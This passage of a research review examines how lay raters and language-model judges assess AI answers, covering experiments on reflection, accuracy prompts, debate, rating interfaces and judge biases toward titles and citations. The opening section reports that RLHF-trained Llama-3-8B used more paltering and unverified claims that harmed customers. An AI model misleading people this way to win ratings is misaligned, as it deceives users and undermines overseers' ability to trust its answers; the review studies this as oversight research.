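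The table shows how much more often Llama-3-8B used each kind after RLHF, in the shop and in a wider test with 100 assistant roles. The last column estimates, in the study's own units, how much each kind changed the value that people playing the customer got from their purchase after RLHF.

| | Shop | 100 roles | Effect on purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | +39.8 points | +9.4 points | +0.08 |
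| Weasel words | +26.8 points | +9.9 points | +0.04 |
| Paltering | +57.8 points | +7.9 points | −0.89 |
| Unverified claims | +55.6 points | +9.4 points | −0.53 |

Empty rhetoric, the kind of talk most like the meaningless sentences in the surveys, became more common but did not lead to worse purchases. Paltering, which means making specific claims that are true but leave out something important, harmed customers most. Its estimated harm nearly doubled after training, from 0.49 to 0.89. Such claims are hard to catch without the missing information.

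The increases were much smaller outside the shop setting in which the model was trained. They also depend on how another AI system, o3-mini, labeled the answers. When the researchers compared its labels with people's, o3-mini agreed with the human majority between 70% and 90% of the time, depending on the kind of language.

But the human raters hardly agreed with one another, scoring between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. When at least 80% of them gave the same verdict, the AI judge always matched it, so the clear cases seem reliable. In the many unclear cases, the majority verdict is a weak standard for testing the AI judge. If a developer asked two or three lay raters to flag misleading answers, the flags would depend heavily on whom they asked.

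## Trials of reflection, accuracy prompts and assistance for raters

Making raters slow down might help them catch mistakes they would otherwise miss through haste. If they lack the knowledge to see a mistake, however, slowing down might only make them more suspicious of every answer, including the correct ones. That suspicion can raise scores in an experiment where many answers are wrong, but it doesn't make raters better at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

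### Explaining one's reasons

The psychologists Shane Littrell, Ethan Meyers and Jonathan Fugelsang tested a remedy they call explanatory reflection. *Explanatory reflection reduces pseudo-profound bullshit receptivity, study finds* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2024) describes the procedure. Participants rated statements, explained in as much detail as they could what each one meant and why they had given it that rating, and then rated the statements again. Each experiment had between 112 and 143 participants. Some rated the profundity of random sentences and motivational quotations, others the truth of real and nonsensical scientific statements, and others the accuracy of true and false headlines.

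Explaining made people less impressed by the pseudo-profound sentences. It had no effect on ratings of the scientific nonsense or the false headlines.

Littrell suggests that reflection works when people already know something about the topic or when the wording itself is suspicious. Someone who tries to explain "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty" soon finds that they can't, and because the words are all ordinary, they have reason to blame the sentence rather than their own ignorance. A lay reader can't explain a nonsensical statement about particle physics either, but would have the same trouble with a true one. A false headline is easy to explain because its meaning is clear, but explaining it doesn't show whether the event happened. Most wrong chatbot answers resemble either the false headline or the physics statement.

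Half the participants saw the statements attributed to well-known leaders, scientists or news organisations. Littrell says that in some cases scientific nonsense and false news attributed to such sources were nearly as convincing as true statements from an anonymous source, even after people had reflected.

Kara-Yakoubian mentions no comparison group that rated everything twice without explaining. If there was none, some of the drop could come from rereading the sentences, although rereading should then have lowered the other ratings too. Kara-Yakoubian also does not report whether explaining lowered the ratings of motivational quotations, which would have shown whether people became more discerning or just more critical in general.

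Littrell suggests that other instructions might work better, such as asking people why a claim might be wrong or what evidence supports it. An experiment reported in *A simple cognitive vaccine can make you more resistant to misinformation* (Dolan, 2025) provides some support for this. A short message promoting actively open-minded thinking, the habit of looking for evidence against one's own view, reduced belief in false information. The findings suggest that it also helped people tell real news from fake.

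### Reminders to think about accuracy

Accuracy prompts take much less effort. Before deciding which headlines to share, a person judges whether a single unrelated headline is accurate. This is meant to remind them to think about accuracy. The theory is that most people don't want to spread falsehoods and could often recognize them, but while scrolling they are thinking about something else, such as whether their friends will be amused.

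In 2022 Pennycook and Rand pooled 20 experiments on accuracy prompts by their own research group, with 26,863 participants. The prompts reduced people's intentions to share false headlines by about 10% compared with the control group, so people who would otherwise have shared 30 of 100 false headlines would share about 27. Because the prompts mostly affected false headlines, they slightly improved people's discernment in what they were willing to share.

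In a 2021 replication of an experiment with headlines about COVID-19, an independent team led by Jon Roozenbeek found no effect in the first 701 participants and a small effect after adding another 882. It is also unclear how long the effect lasts. Pennycook and Rand found no significant weakening from one headline to the next, but only within a single session.

These experiments measured what people would share, not what they believed. A rater who is asked whether an answer is correct is already thinking about accuracy, so a reminder probably adds little, and it can't give them knowledge of pharmacology they lack. A reminder might help more when raters pick the answer they prefer or click a thumbs-up button, since neither task mentions accuracy.

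### Answers that admit doubt

The warning can also be part of the AI's answer. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues tested this with 404 people who answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with first-person doubts, as in the title, people had less confidence in the system, agreed with it less often and got more questions right. Impersonal doubts, such as "It's not clear, but...", had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

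In an exploratory analysis, the gain came from people accepting fewer wrong answers, though they still accepted some. That is useful, but they may have trusted the system less in general. If so, the same wording could lower their scores with a more accurate AI. An expression of doubt helps people tell right answers from wrong ones only if it appears more often on the wrong ones, as in the simulation where Steyvers and colleagues matched the wording to the model's confidence.

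### Questions before accepting

Cognitive forcing means designing a system so that people have to think before they can accept its suggestion. According to Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), earlier work by Buçinca and colleagues found that this reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than ordinary explanations did, but people often found the most effective versions frustrating.

Ghosh and colleagues tested two kinds of question on 214 people, who reviewed plans and drafts by GPT-4o for five writing tasks. The researchers had planted errors in three of the five. One group first had to identify the assumptions behind the steps of the AI's plan. Another had to say how the result would change if a key step were different. A third group answered both kinds of question, and a control group answered neither.

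People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and those who imagined changes accepted significantly more, the most of any group. The assumptions group also rejected the fewest sound drafts, although that difference could be due to chance. Neither group differed significantly from the control group in how many faulty drafts it accepted, so the trial is stronger evidence for choosing the assumptions question over the other one than for asking either question at all.

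A second analysis, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, appears to contradict the first. In it, the odds of accurate feedback in the assumptions group are only 0.45 times those in the control group. However, it ranks the four groups in exactly the reverse order of the simple averages, and it shows people doing better on the drafts with planted errors, while the simple averages show them doing worse. Ghosh and colleagues still describe the two rankings as consistent. One likely explanation is that the analysis was predicting *inaccurate* feedback. In that case, looking for assumptions roughly doubled the odds of accurate feedback (1 / 0.45 ≈ 2.2), a considerably better result than the simple comparisons suggest.

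Participants thought the question about changes was more helpful, although it was associated with the worst results. In Sabouri and colleagues' experiment on styles of advice, one style responded to a claim with a question. For the claim that Phil Knight founded ASICS, participants learned that he co-founded Nike and then read, "How are Nike and ASICS connected?", which doesn't help someone who doesn't already know the answer. This style took participants 18 seconds longer than a direct statement of the evidence and brought no reliable gain in accuracy.

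Sabouri and colleagues also found that people became more confident after every style of advice, including those that did not reliably make them more accurate. Getting people to think longer may therefore make them more confident without improving their judgement.

### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

Researchers who study scalable oversight look for ways a weaker judge, such as a lay rater, can check the work of a more capable AI. In an influential early experiment, Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people who could talk to a chatbot did better on hard questions than either people or the chatbot alone. Bowman and colleagues suggested that cross-examining the chatbot was part of the reason.

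However, when Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) went back to the transcripts in *Confirmation Bias*, they found that each additional message was associated with 7% lower odds of a correct answer. In 399 attempts at MMLU exam questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly. They did best when they sent no messages.

People probably ask more questions when the problem is hard, so this doesn't show that asking more did any harm. But it is not what one would expect if success depended on cross-examining the model. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people used a simpler strategy, answering the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise going along with the model. The second part of the experiment fits this explanation. The questions there were about long stories that nobody had time to read, so people knew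 little in advance, and the number of messages was no longer related to how well they did.

The strategy can beat both the person and the model without anyone noticing a single flaw in an answer. Suppose a person feels sure on a share *k* of the questions and is right on a share *c* of those, while the model is right on a share *r* of all questions, regardless of what the person knows. Their combined accuracy is

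$$A=kc+(1-k)r,\qquad A-r=k(c-r)$$

The person helps only if *c* is greater than *r*, that is, if they are right more often than the model when they feel sure. The table assumes that they feel sure on 30% of the questions and are right on 90% of those.

| Model alone | Person with model | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 69% | +9 points |
| 90% | 90% | 0 |
| 99% | 96.3% | −2.7 points |

With the best of these models, the person makes the results worse by overruling it. On the other 70% of the questions, they accept every wrong answer, however good or bad the model is. As models improve, a larger share of their remaining mistakes is also likely to be on questions that lay people can't answer, so the person can catch even fewer.

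### Reading an argument for each answer

People may defer because they hear only one side. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a longer version of the same paper, describes an experiment in which 192 people each answered four questions with two options. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants first gave their own estimate and then talked to GPT-3.5. Half of them began by reading two AI-written arguments, one for each option.

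When asked directly, the model was right on exactly three of each person's four questions. People got 55% right by themselves. After talking to the model, they got 69% right if they had not read the two arguments and 73% if they had. Both scores are below the 75% they would have got by copying the model's direct answers, although the difference between 73% and 75% is small enough that it could be chance.

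Reading both arguments made people more cautious. Their average shift towards the model's answer was equivalent to going from 50% to about 74% confidence in it, compared with 50% to about 83% for those who had not read the arguments. They also got more questions right when the model was wrong. But there was no sign that the arguments had made them better at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones, and overall accuracy did not clearly improve. Their probabilities were, if anything, worse. The average Brier score, which measures the squared distance between stated probabilities and the truth (lower is better), was 0.376 with the arguments and 0.329 without.

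So the remedy seems to have lowered trust in general, although the model was wrong only a quarter of the time.

In 72 conversations, people reached the right answer even though GPT-3.5 had been wrong when asked directly. In 20 of these, the model switched to supporting the right answer. In 40 others, people got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the answer from its responses, or did both. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and a more consistent one would give people fewer chances to spot its errors.

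### Twenty minutes of research

The main experiment gave people far more time. Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 British freelancers, who worked through 48 questions on the same kinds of subjects over several weeks. For each one, they gave an initial probability, read an answer by GPT-4 and gave a new probability. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and gave a final probability. They knew that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Its answers were right 75% of the time.

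Half of them also received six research questions that the same model had written to help them test its answer. This group got 73% of the questions right, compared with 74% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Neither group did better than someone who simply copied the model's answers, although each participant spent roughly 16 hours on research.

On average, participants became more confident in the model's answer after researching it, whether it was right or wrong, though their confidence rose less when it was wrong. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. One wrote of a medical question that the only possible conclusion was that the AI was correct.

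This is partly logical. Suppose a reader starts with 75% confidence, and research turns up a contradiction for 30% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. Finding no contradiction should then raise the reader's confidence to about 80%, even if the answer is wrong, while finding one should lower it to 33%. Averaged over all the wrong answers, confidence should fall from 75% to about 66%, but the participants' confidence rose.

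Recchia and colleagues blame confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that supports what one already believes. People may have counted every fact that matched some part of the model's answer as support for its conclusion. The web may also have been misleading on these questions, as in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues. Only 12 of the 48 answers were wrong, so a few such cases could have affected the result a good deal.

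The research questions may have failed because they weren't very good. Specialists judged that only 39% of the questions about wrong answers would lead a non-expert in a useful direction, compared with 55% of those the model had marked as high priority. A lay reader has no way of knowing which questions to follow, and working through a list of sensible-looking ones can take up the whole 20 minutes. An exploratory analysis suggests the list may even have made people less discerning. Those who had it moved as far towards the model's wrong answers as those who didn't, but not as far towards its right ones.

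Every participant had committed to an estimate before seeing the model's answer. Answering first seemed to help the teams in *AI, Take the Wheel*, but it may offer little protection when the first answer is mostly a guess.

### Debates before lay judges

In a debate, two AI models argue for different answers and a person who doesn't know the subject decides which is right. The idea is that each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, and that judging an objection is easier than thinking of one. Trusting AI in general doesn't help the judge, because there is an AI on each side. If judges do better than chance, they must be telling stronger arguments from weaker ones or drawing on what they already know.

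The best-known test of debate, by Khan and colleagues in 2024, had AI debaters argue over questions about stories that only the debaters could read. They could quote passages, and judges could see which quotations were genuine. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who answered without a debate. In an earlier experiment, by Michael and colleagues in 2023, the debaters were human experts. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, and 74% after hearing a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

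These effects are large compared with those of the other remedies, and they suggest that lay people can judge an argument when someone competent is attacking it. Khan and colleagues also found, as Recchia and colleagues note, that when judges heard only one adviser, a more capable adviser made them less accurate because they agreed with it more often.

However, an adviser that is wrong half the time is a weak baseline. Someone who always believes it scores 50%, whereas someone who always believes a real chatbot may score 75% or much more. In a fairer comparison, the model argues for its own answer. Recchia and colleagues know of no published test in which human judges using any such method, debate included, did better than they would with a frontier model that gave its own answer and reasons. They didn't test full debates, and the arguments in their first experiment allowed no replies, so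 their disappointing results are only weak evidence against debate.

The story questions also suited debate because a genuine quotation from the story is evidence that any reader can understand. In a dispute about drug doses, both sides might quote genuine studies, and the judge would still have to know which one applies to the patient.

### Help with choosing between two answers

In *DxHF*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested a way to help people give preference ratings, where they choose the better of two answers. None of the trials above used such ratings. The researchers say they knew of no earlier study that tried to improve preference ratings by doing more than showing people the two texts.

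Their interface breaks both answers into short claims, each with a single piece of information. It fades claims that are less relevant to the user's question and links similar claims in the two answers so that raters can see where the answers differ. This format might also weaken some surface cues, since a confident tone or an elegant layout is harder to convey in a list of short claims. But an answer padded with extra facts would still look fuller than a brief one.

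In a trial with 160 online workers, the interface raised accuracy by 4.7% (p < 0.05), and by 6.4% when raters were uncertain (p < 0.01). It added an average of 18 seconds to each comparison. Shi and colleagues say the interface suits comparisons of facts or instructions better than judgements about tone, style or coherence.

"Accurate" here means that a rater chose the same answer as the people who originally rated the pair for Anthropic. If those people had preferred a well-written falsehood, a rater who spotted the error would have been marked wrong. The trial therefore shows that the interface helps raters agree with earlier raters, perhaps because they read more carefully, but not that it helps them choose correct answers more often. Unlike Arena's factuality ranking, the interface leaves the rater to decide whether each claim is true.

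Developers can also discard some ratings instead of trying to change how raters judge. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many ratings don't express a real preference, because people asked for an opinion will often make one up on the spot. When they removed annotators with highly inconsistent answers from data collected for RLHF, the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful reversed for 18.6% of the prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

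Changes this large mean that a developer's choice of raters can decide what a model learns. They don't show that the new verdicts are better, and questions about harm often have no agreed answer to check the verdicts against. For factual questions, the filter would also miss an important kind of bad rater, someone who always picks the longer answer, because their choices are perfectly consistent.

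## Tests of language models as judges in place of lay raters

Developers increasingly use one language model to grade another's answers, a practice called LLM-as-a-judge. Given a question with one or two answers, the judge produces a score or picks the better answer. It works faster than people and costs less, which is why Liang and colleagues used o3-mini to label misleading answers on a large scale. Its training data also includes far more pharmacology than most lay raters have read. But because it learned from text that people wrote, and often from their ratings, it may also give too much weight to titles, citations and expert-sounding prose.

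### GPT-4 and the pseudo-profound sentences

*Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness* (Herrera-Berg, Vergara Browne and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 and five other models, all now old, on the empty sentences from the 2015 surveys, with the same instructions and five-point scale. GPT-4 rated the sentences' profoundness at 3.70 on average, compared with 2.56 from people.

GPT-4 ranked dull truths, empty sentences and motivational quotations in the same order as people did. It rated all three higher than people did, by amounts that did not differ significantly, so it seems to have overrated sentences in general rather than empty ones in particular. With only ten dull truths and ten quotations, however, the test could have missed a modest difference. Most of the other models overrated the empty sentences in particular, so they were worse than people at telling empty statements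 from meaningful ones. The exception, Tk-Instruct, gave low ratings to everything, including the quotations.

Models may also have seen published test material in training. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), GPT-4's moral ratings of published scenarios had a 0.99 correlation with people's. Rewording the scenarios changed people's ratings a good deal but GPT-4's hardly at all, and the correlation fell to 0.53. Herrera-Berg and colleagues had guarded against prior exposure by adding 60 new empty sentences, which got about the same ratings as the published ones.

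### Worked examples and step-by-step prompts

Herrera-Berg and colleagues then tried to improve the ratings with two prompting methods. The first, few-shot prompting, puts worked examples in the prompt, in this case one or three empty sentences with an explanation that such sentences are not profound because their words mean nothing together. The second, chain-of-thought prompting, asks a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. This often helps with arithmetic because the model can use each written step to work out the next.

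The examples lowered GPT-4's ratings of empty sentences to about the human level but did not change its ratings of dull truths and quotations. GPT-4 had therefore become better at telling empty sentences from the other two kinds, not just stricter. The step-by-step prompts made no significant difference.

However, the researchers limited each model to a single token for its rating. GPT-4 could not write out any steps, so the result is very little evidence about reasoning. Reasoning might still have failed, because a judge has to know what counts as empty, and the examples supplied that standard. A model that reasons carefully about a vague sentence may find a meaning for it, as Dalton argued that human readers can.

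The comparison with people also slightly favors GPT-4, because it had examples that pointed out nonsense and the people had no such warning. A developer using this method has to know which mistakes to illustrate, since examples of empty phrases won't help a judge spot a wrong dose.

### What one pair of Llama models can show

Herrera-Berg and colleagues also compared Llama-2 13B with and without RLHF. The version with RLHF rated statements higher, and the researchers suggest that RLHF may make models too credulous.

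One pair of models can't establish this. Chat models usually also train on example conversations, which could have had the same effect, and a model without that training may use a rating scale differently. Another pair might show the opposite result. A proper test would compare versions of several models saved just before and just after RLHF.

*Mapping 'Profundity' in LLMs* (Thomas, 2026), a student project, examined the newer Llama-3 8B's internal representations of 600 statements. A simple classifier used the numbers in these representations to sort the statements into profound, pseudo-profound and mundane, and was correct for 98% of them. A model could thus overrate nonsense even though it internally represents the difference between nonsense and profundity. But Thomas built the pseudo-profound statements from 130 templates and took the profound ones from famous writers, so the classifier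 may have detected templates and literary style.

The chat version of Llama-3 seemed to mix the categories more than the original did. But Thomas measured the chat version by asking it how similar pairs of statements were, and measured the original using its internal numbers, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of RLHF either.

### Nonsense questions for newer models

No one seems to have published a repeat of the profundity ratings with models from 2025 or 2026. The nearest test is probably BullshitBench, which Peter Gostev wrote and Arena describes on its site. Its 100 questions, on software, finance, law, medicine and physics, combine real technical terms in ways that make no sense. A model passes if it objects to the question instead of answering it.

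Pass rates ranged from 2% to 91% across 88 model configurations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 91%, GPT-5.4 48% and the older GPT-4o 12%. More reasoning did not reliably raise pass rates, and it lowered them in several model families. Arena suggests that reasoning training teaches models to solve any problem they are given without checking whether it should be answered.

Since all 100 questions are nonsense, a model that objected to every question would get a perfect score. A survey with only false headlines has the same weakness. The graders were three language models, including the top scorer, and they agreed on about 80% of the outcomes. Answering a question is also a different task from judging someone else's answer.

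### Endorsements from students and physicians

Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, tested how models respond to an endorser's level of expertise. They gave 11 open models exam questions in mathematics, law and medicine, each followed by a line such as "A person who is Professor thinks the answer is B." The endorser had one of four levels of expertise, and the endorsed answer could be right or wrong.

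The table shows the clearest case, an eight-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on medical questions. Without any endorsement it got 54.3% right.

| Endorser | Right answer endorsed | Wrong answer endorsed |
|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | −12.7 points | −1.9 points |
| Third-year medical student | −4.9 points | −3.3 points |
| Chief medical resident | +11.6 points | −9.3 points |
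| Board-certified physician | +38.1 points | −35.6 points |

When a physician endorsed the wrong answer, accuracy fell to about 19%, below the 25% expected from guessing. The model also became more confident. Mammen and colleagues measured confidence by entropy, which is highest when a model gives every option the same probability and zero when it gives one option all the probability. A physician's wrong endorsement lowered entropy by 0.26, while wrong endorsements from the three lower ranks raised it by 0.11 to 0.13. Because the model got about four in five of these questions wrong, most of the added confidence was probably in wrong answers.

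Students' endorsements of right answers lowered accuracy, perhaps because the model treated a beginner's approval as a reason to choose another answer. Other models' results were less regular. Qwen-2.5-14B's accuracy on the same questions was 18 points higher when a first-year student endorsed a wrong answer, but this gain shrank as the endorser's rank rose and became a small loss with the physician.

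Deferring to a physician is not foolish for a model that gets barely half the questions right. If the physician is right on a share *q* of the questions, the model's accuracy is

$$A=0.924\,q+0.187\,(1-q)$$

This exceeds 54.3% once the physician is right 48% of the time, and reaches 85% when the physician is right 90% of the time. But for a judge of AI answers, the endorsement may be part of the text being graded, and any chatbot can write that a physician approved its answer.

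Style may affect models much as a title does. Mammen and colleagues measured the average difference in models' internal activity between correct answers written in the style of a professor and those written in the style of a high-school student. When they subtracted this difference from a model's activity as it ran, the model became less likely to follow a physician's wrong endorsement, even though the texts used to calculate the difference contained no titles. This suggests that learned-sounding prose and explicit titles partly share an internal representation.

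### Judges that write out their reasoning

Mammen and colleagues conclude that reasoning models were no safer than other models. But they read each answer directly from the model's output probabilities, so the four reasoning models never wrote out the reasoning that is supposed to help them. Two of the four also scored close to chance on these medical questions even without an endorsement.

Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) ran a better test in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, because the reasoning models they tested wrote out their steps. The researchers attached false claims of authority to wrong answers and compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, a related model without the reasoning training.

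| Subject | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 60% → 33% | 94% → 91% |
| Chemistry | 51% → 20% | 91% → 78% |
| History | 67% → 49% | 69% → 52% |
| Psychology | 78% → 66% | 82% → 70% |

Reasoning protected R1 well against a mistaken authority in mathematics, where a model can work out the answer. It made no difference in history and psychology, where a model mostly has to have learned the answer already. Likewise, reflection doesn't help people with questions that mostly require knowing the answer beforehand.

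Even this pattern isn't reliable. A smaller reasoning model built from Llama 3.3 lost more accuracy than Llama 3.3 itself in three of the four subjects. Reasoning models also had their own weakness, favoring the later of two answers more often when Wang and colleagues inserted a phrase such as "wait, let me think about it" between them.

Asking a judge to re-examine its own reasoning reduced bias on factual questions by up to 16%. Worked examples helped by up to 27% when judges compared answers by human preference, but their effect on factual questions was inconsistent. This may be because examples mainly convey what the developer wants and can't supply missing facts.

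### Experts, friends and other models

In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) gave four language models yes-or-no questions and told them that one, three, five or nine advisers had all given the same answer. The advisers were described as friends, experts or other language models, and their answer was wrong half the time. The table shows how often the models gave the wrong answer without advice (as a range across the four models) and when nine advisers had endorsed it.

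| Questions | No advice | Nine experts | Nine other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 10–12% | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| Multi-step reasoning | 4–11% | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| Moral judgement | 13–38% | 63.9% | 38.7% |

On the reading questions, wrong answers attributed to nine experts raised the models' error rate by about 25 points, while those attributed to nine other models raised it by only about 5. Answers attributed to friends had about the same influence as those attributed to other models. Some deference to experts is reasonable, since nine real experts would seldom all be wrong, but the models could have checked these answers against the passage.

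In a second experiment, one person and one language model disagreed. The tested models kept their original answer in about nine cases out of ten, even when the person was an expert. When they did change it, they sided with an expert 81% to 95% of the time, compared with 28% to 40% for a friend.

This seems to conflict with the fallacy experiment by Nahar and colleagues, where source labels hardly affected models. But those labels identified the author only as a human or an AI, without mentioning expertise. The task may matter too. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash compared pairs of answers with invented source labels. They favored answers attributed to an expert most, followed by those attributed to a human, a language model, and an unknown source. A label has more room to influence a choice between two explanations or stories than a rating of one argument's logic.

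The labels never appeared in either judge's written reasons, which were about clarity, fluency or completeness. Developers could therefore detect the bias only by changing the label and checking whether the verdict changed.

### Fake citations and the judges of 2026

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested five recent models as judges, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. They counted a judge as biased if a cue changed clearly more than 5 verdicts in 100, beyond the changes they saw when they sent the same prompt twice.

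Answer order, which is well known to bias older judges, had little effect on the new ones, and none was biased by a claim that most people preferred the worse answer. But a fake citation biased three of the five when it was attached to the worse answer, and all five when it was attached to the better one. Since a judge normally starts out preferring the better answer, the second result suggests that these models often marked answers down for a dubious citation. That is better than rewarding irrelevant citations, as visitors to Search Arena seemed to do, but it can still make a good answer lose.

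Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which are cheaper judges that return a probability for each option and write no text. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. Both answers in that test were correct and differed only in clarity and coherence, so a model that chose wrongly preferred a less clear or coherent answer, not a false one. Models were biased even when they were well calibrated.

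### Replacing lay raters or assisting them

*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024) reports that in dietetics and mental health, a model judge agreed with lay users 80% of the time, more often than with specialists. Telling the model to act as an expert raised its agreement with specialists and lowered its agreement with lay users to 76%. High agreement with lay raters is therefore a weak reason to trust a model judge, since it may mean only that the judge favors the same kinds of answers they do.

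For factual questions, the stronger case for using a model as the judge is that it knows more than lay raters. Developers can test this against answers that specialists have checked. They can also remove some cues from an answer before the model judges it, such as claims about who wrote or approved it, but an expert-sounding tone is harder to remove.

A model might be more useful alongside a person if the two make different mistakes. Nahar and colleagues found some sign that they do. People were more lenient towards hasty generalizations, while models were more lenient towards appeals to nature and tradition.

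Suppose a lay rater accepts 50% of wrong answers, a model judge accepts 30%, and their mistakes are independent. If either can reject an answer, the pair accepts only 15% of wrong answers. But if each also rejects 10% of right answers, together they reject 19%. If the model instead misses only errors that the rater also misses, the pair accepts 30% of wrong answers, the same as the model alone, and the rater's only effect is that more right answers are rejected.

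People who see an AI's verdict first often adopt it, as the puzzle and film experiments showed, and this would make the rater's mistakes more like the model's. A developer who wants two separate checks should therefore record the rater's verdict before showing them the model's.
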